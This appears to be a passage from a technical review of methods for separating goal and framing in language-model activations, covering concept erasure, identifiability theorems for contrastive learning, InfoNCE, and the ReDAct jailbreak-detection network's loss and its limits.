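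Claflin selected the feature that varied most across the four kinds of text, set it to several fixed values, and measured how this changed the scores the model gave to formal, casual, emotional and neutral words. The effect of formality depended on emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, since Claflin picked the most sensitive of 7,500 features and reports no correction for that choice. The test also measured output scores rather than the average activations for the four kinds of text. In the same system, the products accounted for 4.5% of the correction to the autoencoder's error, and the sums for the other 95.5%.

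Interactions in outputs can be much larger. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a model's probability of giving a correct answer splits into separate effects for the fact and for the task used to elicit it. The interaction between fact and task explained 41% of the variance in the final model's unnormalised probabilities. However, factors can interact in output probabilities even when their effects on activations add, because the later layers are nonlinear.

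### When the factors are independent but the readings are not

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used crossed sentences to test whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. The first set of 68 sentences described actions ranging from very wrong to very good, each written with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 combined the actions with background objects of different prices. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), so the test sentences alone could not explain a link between the two in a model.

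For each kind of value, Cho and colleagues computed a difference in means from 48 separate pairs of sentences, then projected the test sentences' activations onto it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral and grammatical projections correlated at up to 0.75. The grammatical projection depended on both grammar and morality, while the moral projection depended only on morality.

The training pairs were less well controlled than the test sentences. One grammatical pair contrasts "I go" with "I goes" in the same sentence, but one moral pair contrasts smuggling water into a besieged city with detonating a nuclear device in an ocean trench. The moral vector may therefore also capture differences in topic and scale.

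Even with perfect pairs, projecting onto a difference vector mixes two factors whenever their effects are not perpendicular. With the earlier goal difference (2, 0) and framing difference (1, 3), and no interaction, changing the framing moves the projection onto the goal direction by 1, half as much as changing the goal does. Yet the output of a probe with weights (1, −1/3) changes with the goal and not with the framing. Correlated projections therefore do not prove that a model fails to separate two factors. In Qwen, the correlation between moral and economic projections went from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 at layer 17, so the model does not seem to mix the two in the same way in every layer.

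Qwen's ratings are better evidence. Its grammar ratings rose with its moral ratings (r = 0.46), and it gave well-formed sentences about cruel acts low marks for grammar. Intervening on the moral component of its activations raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. But in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was only 0.07 to 0.12.

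### Factors with many values

A factor with two values has one difference vector, but the differences between the averages for ten goals can span up to nine dimensions. To find the main directions, a researcher subtracts the overall mean from each goal's average, stacks the results as rows of a matrix, and applies singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation between the goal averages each one explains. The leading directions form a goal subspace.

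The outcome changes if the rows are individual activations instead of averages. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, write the covariance of two pooled groups as

(spread within the groups) + pq · δδᵀ

where p and q are the groups' shares and δ is the difference between their means. The leading directions may come from either term. If prompts with the same goal differ greatly in length, the first "goal direction" may mostly encode length.

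In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) looked for activation subspaces in natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,800 pairs of hypotheses, each with an original and an edited version, covering six types of edit with 300 pairs each. For example, negation changes "the company hired engineers" to "the company did not hire engineers", and abstraction replaces "engineers" with "staff". In four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, they subtracted the original hypothesis's activation from the edited one's and fitted a four-dimensional subspace for each type of edit.

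A classifier using the projections onto these subspaces identified the edit in 85% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model and component, against 17% by chance. The subspaces were less distinct than this accuracy suggests. At the best layer, when projected onto an edit's subspace, that edit's differences had 1.16 to 2.07 times the squared length of other edits' differences. This may be partly because Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted each edit's average difference before the decomposition, so the subspace describes how examples vary around the average effect and need not include the effect itself.

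Missing combinations are a bigger problem. In this data set, negation, antonyms and changed quantifiers always produce a contradiction, while the other three edits always produce a neutral pair. Half of the twelve combinations of edit and label therefore have no examples, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of negation from the effect of contradiction. Aljaafari and colleagues estimate that directions associated with the label account for 87.8% of the variance in the activation differences.

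They also compared edits with the same label, which the design does allow. Accuracy averaged 54% among contradictions and 66% among neutral pairs, where chance is 33%. The activations therefore contain some information about the edit beyond the label. Part of that information may be simple wording, since negation raised the median hypothesis length from 6 to 8 tokens and antonyms left it at 5.

Steering with vectors from these differences changed the predictions of three models but had almost no effect on the fourth, Gemma-3-4B, which had the most distinct subspaces. The average difference did better than the leading singular direction in 20 of the 33 comparisons that weren't ties, but this advantage was not significant. These tests counted label changes, so a vector that encoded only "contradiction" could also pass them.

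### Erasing a factor

Another approach is to delete the framing and keep everything else. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe for the framing, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new probes fail. This can also remove information about the goal. In the running example without an interaction, the averages could be (3, 3) and (1, 3) for plain prompts and (2, 0) and (0, 0) for stories. The first probe uses the second coordinate, so projection removes it. Plain prompts are now at 3 and 1 and stories at 2 and 0. Their averages still differ, so a second round removes the remaining coordinate, which is the only one that distinguishes the goals. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but each round can still remove part of the goal.

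LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does the job in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. For a factor with two values it computes

h′ = h − d · (w·(h − m))

where d is the difference in means for the framing, m is the overall mean, and w is a probe proportional to Σ⁻¹d, scaled so that w·d = 1. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The probe measures the framing, and the formula subtracts that amount along d. In the example, d = (1, 3) and w = (0, 1/3). Both summary averages move to (2.5, 1.5) and both translation averages to (0.5, 1.5), which removes the framing and leaves the goal difference at (2, 0).

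The result is midway between the activations for the two framings. It is not the activation of a plain request, and any actual prompt may not produce it. Toker and colleagues had a related difficulty and used LEACE only on a disease-detection task, where a value of zero meant a symptom was absent.

LEACE makes the average activation the same for every framing in the data used to fit it. A linear probe trained on those data with a standard loss can then do no better than guessing from how common each framing is. This holds only approximately on new data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) therefore used separate data to fit the eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. It describes the result as reduced linear accessibility, not the absence of the information.

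Confounding also affects erasure. Suppose the data have the original 80% and 20% shares, and let g′ and f′ be the goal and framing differences that remain after erasure. If erasure makes the averages for plain prompts and stories equal, then f′ + 0.6g′ = 0. So unless g′ is zero, a framing difference of −0.6g′ remains between prompts with the same goal.

Balanced data prevent this, but an interaction between goal and framing can remain. If the three effects point in independent directions and there is no other variation, LEACE removes bB and leaves m + aA + abI. Plain prompts and stories then have the same average activation, but they still differ by 2I among summaries and by −2I among translations. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover the framing by first determining the goal and then checking the sign of the interaction term.

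How much such information remains depends on the factor and the model. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) concludes that most of the syntactic information its models used for translation and semantic parsing was linear, so LEACE removed it effectively. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method for removing nonlinear traces of a factor by projecting activations onto fewer dimensions. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder the erased concept was to recover, and gender became almost unrecoverable from one set of word embeddings. However, each discarded dimension may also carry information about the goal.

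## When do paired examples determine a factor?

Averaging activations exactly separates goal from framing only if their effects add. When they don't, a nonlinear network might still separate them, but a flexible network can fit the same activations in many ways, so its two outputs could be the true factors or mixtures of them.

Unpaired examples do not rule out solutions that mix the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if an unknown nonlinear function mixes several independent factors, no amount of unpaired data is enough to recover them without further assumptions. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for disentangled representations.

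A rotation shows why. Let a and b be independent factors with standard normal distributions, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2

The probability density at a point (a, b) depends only on a² + b², its squared distance from the origin. Rotating (a, b) to (u, v) preserves that distance, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. If a function f turns (a, b) into activations, another function can rotate (u, v) back and then apply f, which gives exactly the same activations. Nobody could therefore tell from the activations whether the real factors are a and b or u and v, even though u and v are each mixtures of a and b, with a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each.

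Other continuous distributions have the same problem. One can stretch and squeeze the scale of each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate the factors, and then reverse the stretching and squeezing to restore the original distributions. Linear mixtures are easier, because Comon showed in 1994 that one can recover independent factors from them, up to order and scale, if the factors are not normally distributed.

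It also isn't enough to know which prompts are stories. Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, compare two unpaired data sets. Two variables, z₁ and z₂, vary in both sets, while a third, s, is zero in the first set and varies in the second. Their counterexample replaces the shared variables with

(z₁ cos s − z₂ sin s, z₁ sin s + z₂ cos s)

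This rotation by the angle s changes nothing in the first data set, where s is zero. It also leaves the distribution of the second data set unchanged, because z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The new "shared" variables therefore fit both data sets perfectly but depend on s. If the first set contains plain requests and the second contains stories, a supposed goal representation could change with the kind of story.

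Lopez and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears if the mixing function is piecewise affine, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces, as in a ReLU network. Language models with attention and smooth activation functions are not piecewise affine.

### What a pair adds

Suppose two examples share a = 1, while b changes from 1 to −1. The rotated variable u then goes from 0 to 1.41, and v goes from 1.41 to 0. If a network must produce one output that is equal for both members of every such pair, that output cannot be u or v.

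Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that paired examples determine the factors under certain conditions. The second example in each pair keeps some of the first example's factor values and has newly drawn values for the other k factors. The learner knows k but not which factors changed. If the factors are independent and continuous, and a smooth, invertible function mixes them, then any model that has this structure and matches the distribution of pairs recovers every factor. The factors' order and scales remain unknown.

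The theorem also requires that each factor have some chance of being the only one held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Suppose the factors are goal, framing and language, and each pair changes exactly one of them. If one pair changes the language and another changes the framing, only the goal stays fixed in both.

If goal and framing are the only factors, a mixture of same-goal and same-framing pairs would in theory be enough to separate them, even without labels for the two kinds of pair, but it would not be clear which recovered factor was the goal. In practice k is often unknown too, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it for each pair by checking which outputs barely change. They trained over 15,000 models on five image data sets and found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

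The assumption of independence is a problem for prompts, because some tasks appear in stories far more often than others.

### Recovering a shared block

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, drop the assumption of independence and aim for less. They divide the variables behind an observation into content c, which both members of a pair share, and style s, which can change. The terms come from work on images, where cropping or recolouring a photo of a dog still leaves a photo of a dog. The pair is x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃), where f is the unknown mixing function.

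An encoder block-identifies the content if its output is ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else. But h can mix content variables, for example by mapping (c₁, c₂) to (c₁ + c₂³, c₂), so the encoder recovers the content as a group without necessarily separating the variables inside it.

The theorems rest on four main assumptions:

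- The function f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so an observation fully determines its content and style.
- Content and style are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere. They may depend on each other, but every combination must be possible.
- Both members of a pair have exactly the same content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and the variables that change can move a little in any direction.

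Theorem 4.3 is about invertible encoders. Let n be the number of content variables and g₁:ₙ the first n outputs of the encoder g. Training minimises the average squared distance

E‖g₁:ₙ(x) − g₁:ₙ(x̃)‖²

Any smooth, invertible encoder that minimizes the loss block-identifies the content. If the encoder didn't have to be invertible, it could reach zero loss by giving the same output for every input.

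Most encoders are not invertible, so Theorem 4.4 prevents this collapse in another way. The encoder now has only n outputs, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term measures alignment, which is how closely the outputs for a pair agree. H is the differential entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. It is highest when the outputs fill the available space evenly, and it is minus infinity when they are all identical. Any smooth encoder that minimises this expression also block-identifies the content.

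The proof first shows that encoders minimising the objective give equal outputs for both members of a pair. For Theorem 4.3, inverting f would achieve this, so the minimum distance is zero and every minimiser must reach it. For Theorem 4.4, von Kügelgen and colleagues construct a function of the content that aligns pairs perfectly and spreads its outputs evenly. With a single content variable, this function is the variable's cumulative distribution function, which maps a standard normal value of 0 to 0.5 and a value of 1 to about 0.84. Since one encoder can achieve both aims, every minimiser must do so.

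The second step shows that outputs which are equal within pairs cannot depend on style. If the output were c + 0.1s, a pair whose style changes from 0.2 to −0.2 would have outputs that differ by 0.04. The fourth assumption gives such pairs a positive probability, so the average distance could not be zero. The general proof uses smoothness to find a small region where the output rises or falls steadily with some style variable, and applies the same argument there. For Theorem 4.4, a last step shows that a smooth function that turns the content into an evenly spread output must be invertible.

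### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to make paired examples similar and other examples dissimilar. Its most common loss is InfoNCE. For one example, called the anchor, let s₊ be its similarity to its partner and s₁, s₂ and so on its similarities to unrelated examples, called negatives. The loss is

−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.1, a partner at similarity 0.8, and two negatives at 0.3 and 0.1, the exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. The loss is −log(2,981/3,004) ≈ 0.008, which is low because the encoder already picks out the partner easily. If the first negative moves up to 0.7, its exponential becomes e⁷ ≈ 1,097 and the loss rises to about 0.31. At a temperature of 1, the same move would raise the loss only from 0.74 to 0.88. A low temperature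 therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the partner.

To compare InfoNCE with Theorem 4.4, write the loss as

−s₊/τ + log(exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))

The first term falls as the partner becomes more similar to the anchor, which improves alignment. The second falls as other examples move away from the anchor. With many negatives, the sum measures how crowded the area around the anchor is, so its logarithm estimates the log density of the outputs there. Entropy is minus the average log density, so reducing the crowding increases entropy.

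This explains why von Kügelgen and colleagues see their theorem as justifying InfoNCE. The match is only approximate, because the sum measures crowding over an area whose width depends on the temperature, which blurs fine detail. The theorem also describes a perfect minimum with unlimited data, which ordinary training may not reach.

### When one factor predicts the other

To test Theorem 4.4, von Kügelgen and colleagues mixed five content and five style variables with a small neural network and used InfoNCE to train an encoder on pairs. They then measured how well a nonlinear regression could predict the original variables from the encoder's five outputs, using R², the share of variance that the regression explains.

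In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) repeated the simulation and added a case in which style depends on content but the variables within each group are otherwise independent.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence | Content and style R², von Kügelgen and colleagues | Content and style R², Daunhawer and colleagues |
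|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 and 0.07 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 and 0.06 | 0.99 and 0.00 |
| 75% | within content and within style | 0.98 and 0.37 | 0.99 and 0.52 |
| 75% | style depends on content | not tested | 1.00 and 0.79 |
| 75% | both kinds | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.99 and 0.81 |

The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly in every case, but the style score rose from 0.07 to 0.80 as the variables became dependent. This rise has two causes, and only one is a fault in the encoder.

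When content variables correlate with one another, fewer than five outputs can hold nearly all the content. The entropy term then pushes the encoder to fill the spare outputs with style. This is real leakage, and an encoder with fewer outputs can reduce it.

When style depends on content, even a perfect content representation predicts style. Suppose s = 2c + e, where c and the noise e are independent and both have variance 1. Then c explains 4 of the 5 units of variance in s, giving an R² of 0.8 without any leakage. This is why the earlier criterion for a goal part without leakage, I(v_A; B | A) = 0, conditions on the goal A.

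### Applying the theorem to goal and framing

Separating goal from framing takes two applications of the theorem. In same-goal pairs, the goal is the content and the framing is part of the style. If the assumptions hold, the encoder outputs v_A = h_A(goal), with h_A invertible. In same-framing pairs, the roles reverse, and a second encoder outputs v_B = h_B(framing).

Same-goal pairs alone are not enough to determine the framing. An invertible encoder trained on them has other outputs besides the aligned ones, but the theorem does not restrict how those outputs mix framing, wording and even the goal. The theorem also does not make v_A and v_B orthogonal, since h_A and h_B can be any invertible functions.

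"Goal" here means whatever the same-goal pairs always share. Prompts have many other properties, and where each one ends up depends on the two sets of pairs:

| | Fixed in same-framing pairs | Varies in same-framing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in same-goal pairs** | in both parts | in the goal part |
| **Varies in same-goal pairs** | in the framing part | in neither part |

If a data set contains prompts in several languages but every pair stays within one language, then language is part of what both kinds of pair share, and it ends up in both v_A and v_B. Similarly, if every rewrite of a request to summarise a rental contract is also about a rental contract, the topic becomes part of the goal. Pairing the request with one to summarise a recipe avoids this, but "goal" then means the operation without its topic. Neither definition is wrong, and the theorem guarantees recovery of what the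 pairs share, whatever researchers call it.

Wibisono and Wang encountered this problem with news headlines in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B write two versions of each of 20,000 headlines, one with the same content and one with the same style. For the second version, they instructed the model to keep the grammatical structure and change the topic to universities. For example, "Analysis: Ukraine war forces United Arab Emirates to hedge" became "Analysis: Rising tuition costs forces Canadian students to hedge".

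Wibisono and Wang found that the resulting style representation mostly captured grammar. When they combined the content of a headline about lettuce in Western Australia with the style of one about investing in sustainable food, the decoder produced "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". They explain that headlines with the same grammatical skeleton probably share a style, but headlines with different skeletons can share one too.

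When paired examples share extra properties, an encoder can also learn those and miss the intended one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of altered images, each showing one of seven kinds of object. The object never changed within a pair, so it was always content. When the images were only cropped to small regions, a classifier using the encoder's outputs identified the object 14% of the time, which is chance level. But the outputs predicted the background colour perfectly. The encoder could apparently match each image to its partner by colour alone. When the alterations also distorted the colours, accuracy in identifying the object rose to 100%.

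A network could match same-goal prompts by their shared topic without learning whether the goal is a summary or a translation. Varying the topic within pairs would remove this shortcut. Negatives that share the topic but differ in goal should also help, because the network cannot use topic alone to distinguish them from the matching prompt.

### How well do texts fit the assumptions?

When a language model rewrites most of a prompt, it is hard to keep the goal exactly the same. Under the theorem, any aspect of the goal that sometimes changes within same-goal pairs counts as style, so the ideal encoder discards it. In practice, Daunhawer and colleagues observed that an encoder with enough capacity also includes properties that pairs share only imperfectly. A few bad rewrites therefore need not destroy the goal part, but for the same reason the encoder also includes any framing that pairs happen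 to share.

Both theorems assume that the researcher knows the number of content variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with too few outputs learns a mixture that omits some content, while one with too many also includes style. Nobody knows how many variables make up the goal of a prompt, so the number of outputs the researcher chooses partly determines what is counted as the goal.

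The requirement that style variables can move in any direction is also hard to meet. Let f measure how story-like a prompt is and ℓ its length, in suitable units, and suppose that every rewrite changes both by the same amount. Rewriting a prompt then leaves ℓ − f unchanged, so an encoder can include this difference in the goal part without any alignment penalty, even though it depends only on framing and length.

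Invertibility fails if the text leaves the goal or framing unclear. For example, "Can you believe this contract?" might be a request for an assessment or a complaint. When the encoder reads activations instead of text, the activations at the chosen layer must also preserve the distinction. The joint density must be positive, so every goal has to be possible with every framing. Data sets that omit awkward combinations, such as a sixty-page translation inside a scene, don't meet this condition.

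### Discrete factors

Theorem 4.4 assumes that content is continuous, and this is the assumption that conflicts most clearly with prompt data. A prompt collection has a finite list of goals, and Farzam and colleagues assume finite lists of both goals and framings, so the theorem doesn't cover ReDAct, the network they train on their pairs.

The problem affects the objective as well as the proof. If there are finitely many goals, an encoder that depends only on the goal has finitely many possible outputs. Their differential entropy is minus infinity, which makes the expression in Theorem 4.4 infinitely large. Adding a little continuous variation from the framing or wording makes the expression finite, so minimising it favours leakage.

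InfoNCE has a milder version of this problem. In a random batch of 256 prompts, an anchor shares its goal with about 2.5 other prompts if there are 100 equally common goals, and with about 25 if there are ten. If training treats these prompts as negatives, it pushes them away from the anchor, and only differences other than the goal can separate them. A researcher who knows the goal labels can exclude these prompts from the negatives.

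Simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues fit this explanation. They used continuous style and five discrete content variables with 3 to 10 possible values each. The encoder always captured the content, but it also captured a significant amount of style when the content variables had few values, and much less when they had many. When content was continuous and style was discrete, predictions of style stayed at chance. In a data set with hundreds of goals and only a handful of framings, the framing part may therefore be more likely than the goal part to capture information about other factors.

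A theorem by Wibisono and Wang avoids the problem by replacing entropy with reconstruction. A network splits a text embedding into a content part and a style part, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from the two. Training uses three losses:

- the error in the rebuilt embedding
- the distance between content parts for texts with the same content
- the distance between style parts for texts with the same style

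If all three losses are zero, each part is a one-to-one function of its factor, even when the factors are discrete. The second and third losses ensure that each part depends only on its own factor. Different goals must also have different content parts. Suppose that summaries and translations had the same content part. A plain summary and a plain translation would also have the same style part, so the decoder would produce the same embedding for both. But the theorem assumes that different combinations of factors have different embeddings, so at least one reconstruction would be wrong.

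This argument compares two goals under the same framing. If all summaries were plain and all translations were stories, the network could put everything in the style part and still reach zero loss. Wibisono and Wang exclude such cases by assuming that content and style are independent. For finite lists, the argument works under the weaker condition that every combination occurs and the training pairs cover them all, even if some are much more common than others.

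One test of the method used simple reviews of food or drink that were either positive or negative. Classifiers identified the type of item with 100% accuracy from the content part and 52% from the style part, where chance is 50%. They identified the sentiment with 53% accuracy from the content part and 100% from the style part. Two published style embeddings revealed whether the item was food or drink in 96% and 97% of cases.

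The reconstruction was less exact than the theorem requires. "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless" became "This tempeh is unpleasant and unattractive", which keeps the item and the sentiment but changes the adjectives. The reviews also had only two factors in a fixed sentence pattern, so the test provides little evidence about whole prompts.

Some discrete factors can be recovered without paired examples. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) gives conditions for recovering binary factors, based on which observed variables depend on which factors. A related result by Lee and Gu requires each factor to have two observed variables that depend on it alone. Single entries of an activation often respond to several concepts, so they are poor candidates for such variables.

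### Other losses and other kinds of pairs

The guarantees extend beyond InfoNCE and beyond pairs of the same kind of data. Daunhawer and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 4.4 for two modalities, such as images and captions, with a separate encoder for each. The encoders recover the content the modalities share and discard details found in only one. The same approach could apply to activations from two language models given the same prompt.

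Their experiment with images and captions again showed the effect of discrete factors. Each caption used one of five phrasings unrelated to its image, so the caption encoder should have discarded the phrasing. A classifier could still identify the phrasing from the encoding in 48% to 80% of cases, depending on the encoding's size, compared with 20% by chance.

Other results use pairs in which every factor can change a little. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, assume that the probability of a partner falls exponentially with

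Σ (|sᵢ − s̃ᵢ|/σᵢ)^β

where sᵢ and s̃ᵢ are the two values of factor i, and σᵢ is the typical size of its changes. They prove that InfoNCE and three other contrastive losses can recover each factor, up to order, scale and sign, without assuming that the factors are independent. The exception is β = 2, when the changes are roughly normal and rotations again become a problem. In simulations with ten factors, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.96 to 1.00 for one of the losses, noise-contrastive estimation, and 0.84 to 0.99 for another, the spectral loss.

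*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) extends identifiability results to non-contrastive methods, such as models that predict later states from earlier ones. It assumes an invertible encoder, normally distributed prediction errors, and predictions that cover the whole space of states.

These results do not cover pairs that keep the goal exactly fixed. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) examines when encoders trained with InfoNCE preserve the distances between the underlying variables. In the paper's standard setting, the variables lie evenly on a sphere and a partner can land anywhere on it. The best encoders then preserve all distances, but they may rotate the sphere and so mix goal with framing. If pairs keep some variables fixed, a map that distorts distances can have a lower loss than any map that preserves them.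 Their corrected loss makes distance-preserving maps among the best solutions, but other maps can do equally well.

Same-goal pairs can therefore isolate the goal without showing how similar different goals are. If summarising is closer to translating than to writing code in the goal part, the reason may be the contrastive training rather than how the language model represents the three tasks.

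## How does a contrastive network split an activation into two factors?

ReDAct, short for Representation Disentanglement on Activations, is a small neural network that Farzam and colleagues attach to one layer of a frozen language model. ICLR lists the work under the title *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*. The network takes an activation h and outputs two vectors, v_A for the goal and v_B for the framing. Since the block-identifiability theorem does not cover finite lists of goals and framings, the case for ReDAct depends on its loss, a separate proof about that loss, and experiments.

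### The two heads and the decoder

Each output comes from its own encoder, called a head. A head multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function (ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and squeezes negative values into the range from −1 to 0), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The hidden layer between the two matrices has 512 units. A decoder with 1,024 hidden units then takes both outputs, joined end to end, and produces a reconstruction ĥ of the original activation.

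For Llama-3-8B, about 8.4 million weights connect these hidden layers to the activation and its reconstruction, roughly a thousandth of the number in the language model. The number of remaining weights depends on the length of v_A and v_B, which Farzam and colleagues do not report. They found that this length had little effect on the separation but did affect jailbreak detection, because anomalies are harder to detect in a high-dimensional space.

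ReDAct splits each token's activation separately. Farzam and colleagues also tried combining the activations of all tokens in a prompt before splitting them, but they found separate tokens easier to interpret and more versatile. Using separate tokens limits what v_A can contain, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that both open with "You are a novelist" have identical activations for those words, whatever the user then requests, so no head can recover the goal from those activations.

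### What the loss rewards

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_A + L_B + λ_orth · L_orth + λ_recon · L_recon

L_A and L_B are InfoNCE losses, one for each head. For the goal head, the anchor and its partner come from a same-goal pair. The negatives are the other prompts in the batch, except those with the anchor's goal, which are masked out. The framing head uses same-framing pairs and masks out prompts with the anchor's framing.

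The mask depends on knowing which prompts share a goal. Farzam and colleagues call the method self-supervised, which is therefore accurate only in the sense that training does not use the goals' names.

L_orth is the average of (v_A·v_B)², the squared inner product of the two heads' outputs for the same activation. L_recon is the average squared distance between h and ĥ, and it stops the heads from discarding information that the decoder needs to reconstruct h.

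Reconstruction does not control which head holds a piece of information. Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for images and captions in *Aligned, yet distinct*. They train small adapters on frozen encoders to split each embedding into a part shared by image and caption and a private part. Reconstruction alone would let the private part repeat shared information, so they first reconstruct each embedding from the shared part and then add a correction from the private part. Their identifiability guarantee still covers only the shared part.

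ReDAct has no such order. Its reconstruction term also works against the contrastive losses. For example, wording usually changes within both kinds of pair, so the contrastive losses push information about it out of both heads. But the decoder has to rebuild the activation, including that information, from v_A and v_B alone, so the reconstruction term pushes it back in.

Farzam and colleagues also describe an optional adversarial classifier, which works against leakage more directly. They used these settings:

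| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of each contrastive loss | 1 |
| Weight of the orthogonality penalty | 0.5 |
| Weight of the reconstruction loss | 1 |
| Weight of the adversarial loss | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 8, with gradients accumulated over 8 batches |
| Passes through the data | 3 |

For Llama-3-8B, one pass takes about 75 minutes on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. Training takes about 4 hours per layer, or 128 hours for separate networks on all 32 layers.

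Accumulating gradients means adding them up over several batches before changing the weights, which gives an effective batch size of 64. Prompts in one batch normally still can't serve as negatives for anchors in another, so each anchor probably has at most seven negatives. The argument that InfoNCE spreads outputs evenly assumes a very large number of negatives.

### What Proposition 4.2 proves

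Proposition 4.2 in Farzam and colleagues' paper describes training with unlimited data and a temperature that approaches zero. If λ_orth and λ_recon are positive and the decoder is flexible enough, any network that reaches the lowest possible loss satisfies

I(A; v_A) = H(A) and I(B; v_B) = H(B)

In other words, v_A determines the goal and v_B determines the framing.

The proof relies on how InfoNCE behaves at low temperatures. If the partner has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the only negative has 0.7, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. If the two similarities are swapped, the same change raises the loss from 1.31 to 10. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss vanishes only if the partner is more similar to the anchor than every negative is.

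Suppose that all outputs have length 1 and that a summary and a translation can both have the output v. With enough data, some batches will contain a summary with output v as the anchor and a translation with output v among the negatives. Their similarity is 1, the maximum, so the anchor's partner cannot be more similar to it than the translation is, and the loss does not vanish. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore gives different goals different outputs, so the output identifies the goal.

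This argument works only if there is at least one network for which all four terms are zero at once. If the activation depends only on goal and framing and determines both, a network that outputs v_A = (a, 0) and v_B = (0, b) meets this condition, where a and b are unit vectors that encode the goal and the framing.

### Two heads that both contain both factors

The proposition shows that each head contains its own factor, but not that it excludes the other one. A network can meet all of its conditions while both heads reveal both factors. Divide each output into four blocks and let

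v_A = (√(1 − ε²) a, εb, 0, 0)

v_B = (0, 0, √(1 − ε²) b, εa)

where ε is a small positive number. Both outputs have length 1, and every term of the loss vanishes in the limit:

- **Orthogonality.** Wherever one output has a nonzero block, the other has zeros, so their inner product is exactly zero for every prompt.
- **Reconstruction.** The decoder can read a and b from the outputs, so it can rebuild any activation that depends only on the two factors.
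- **Contrast.** Suppose that different goals have orthogonal codes, and so do different framings. A same-goal partner then has a similarity of 1 − ε² to the anchor. A negative has a similarity of ε² if it shares the anchor's framing, and 0 if it does not. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.99 against at most 0.01, so L_A goes to zero with the temperature. The same holds for L_B.

Yet dividing the second block of v_A by ε recovers the framing. The extra component doesn't have to be small, because with these codes the partner is more similar than any negative as long as ε² is below 0.5. At ε² = 0.36, more than a third of the squared length of v_A encodes the framing.

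Real activations make the problem worse because they also reflect wording, length and the current token, so the decoder cannot rebuild them from a and b alone. To bring the reconstruction error to zero, the network must add these details to v_A, v_B or both. It can add them as small extra components without raising the contrastive losses in the limit.

### Does a positive temperature remove the extra component?

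InfoNCE penalises the framing component in v_A at any positive temperature, including the 0.1 that ReDAct uses in training. Framing differs within a same-goal pair, so this component makes the partner less similar to the anchor.

*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for the penalty with unlimited negatives, provided that the outputs have length 1 and the two members of a pair follow the same distribution. The loss exceeds its minimum by 2/τ times the misalignment, plus a term for unevenly spread outputs. Misalignment is a quarter of the average squared distance between the two members of a pair. In the four-block example that squared distance is 2ε², so misalignment adds ε²/τ to the loss, or 0.1 when ε and τ are both 0.1. ReDAct's mask changes only the negatives, so it leaves the misalignment term unchanged.

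With seven negatives, the penalty is far smaller. If none of them shares the anchor's framing, the loss for the goal head is log(1 + 7e^(−(1 − ε²)/τ)), which gives these values at ReDAct's temperature:

| Share of v_A's squared length that encodes framing | Loss with seven negatives | Increase in loss with unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00032 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00035 | 0.1 |
| 36% | 0.012 | 3.6 |

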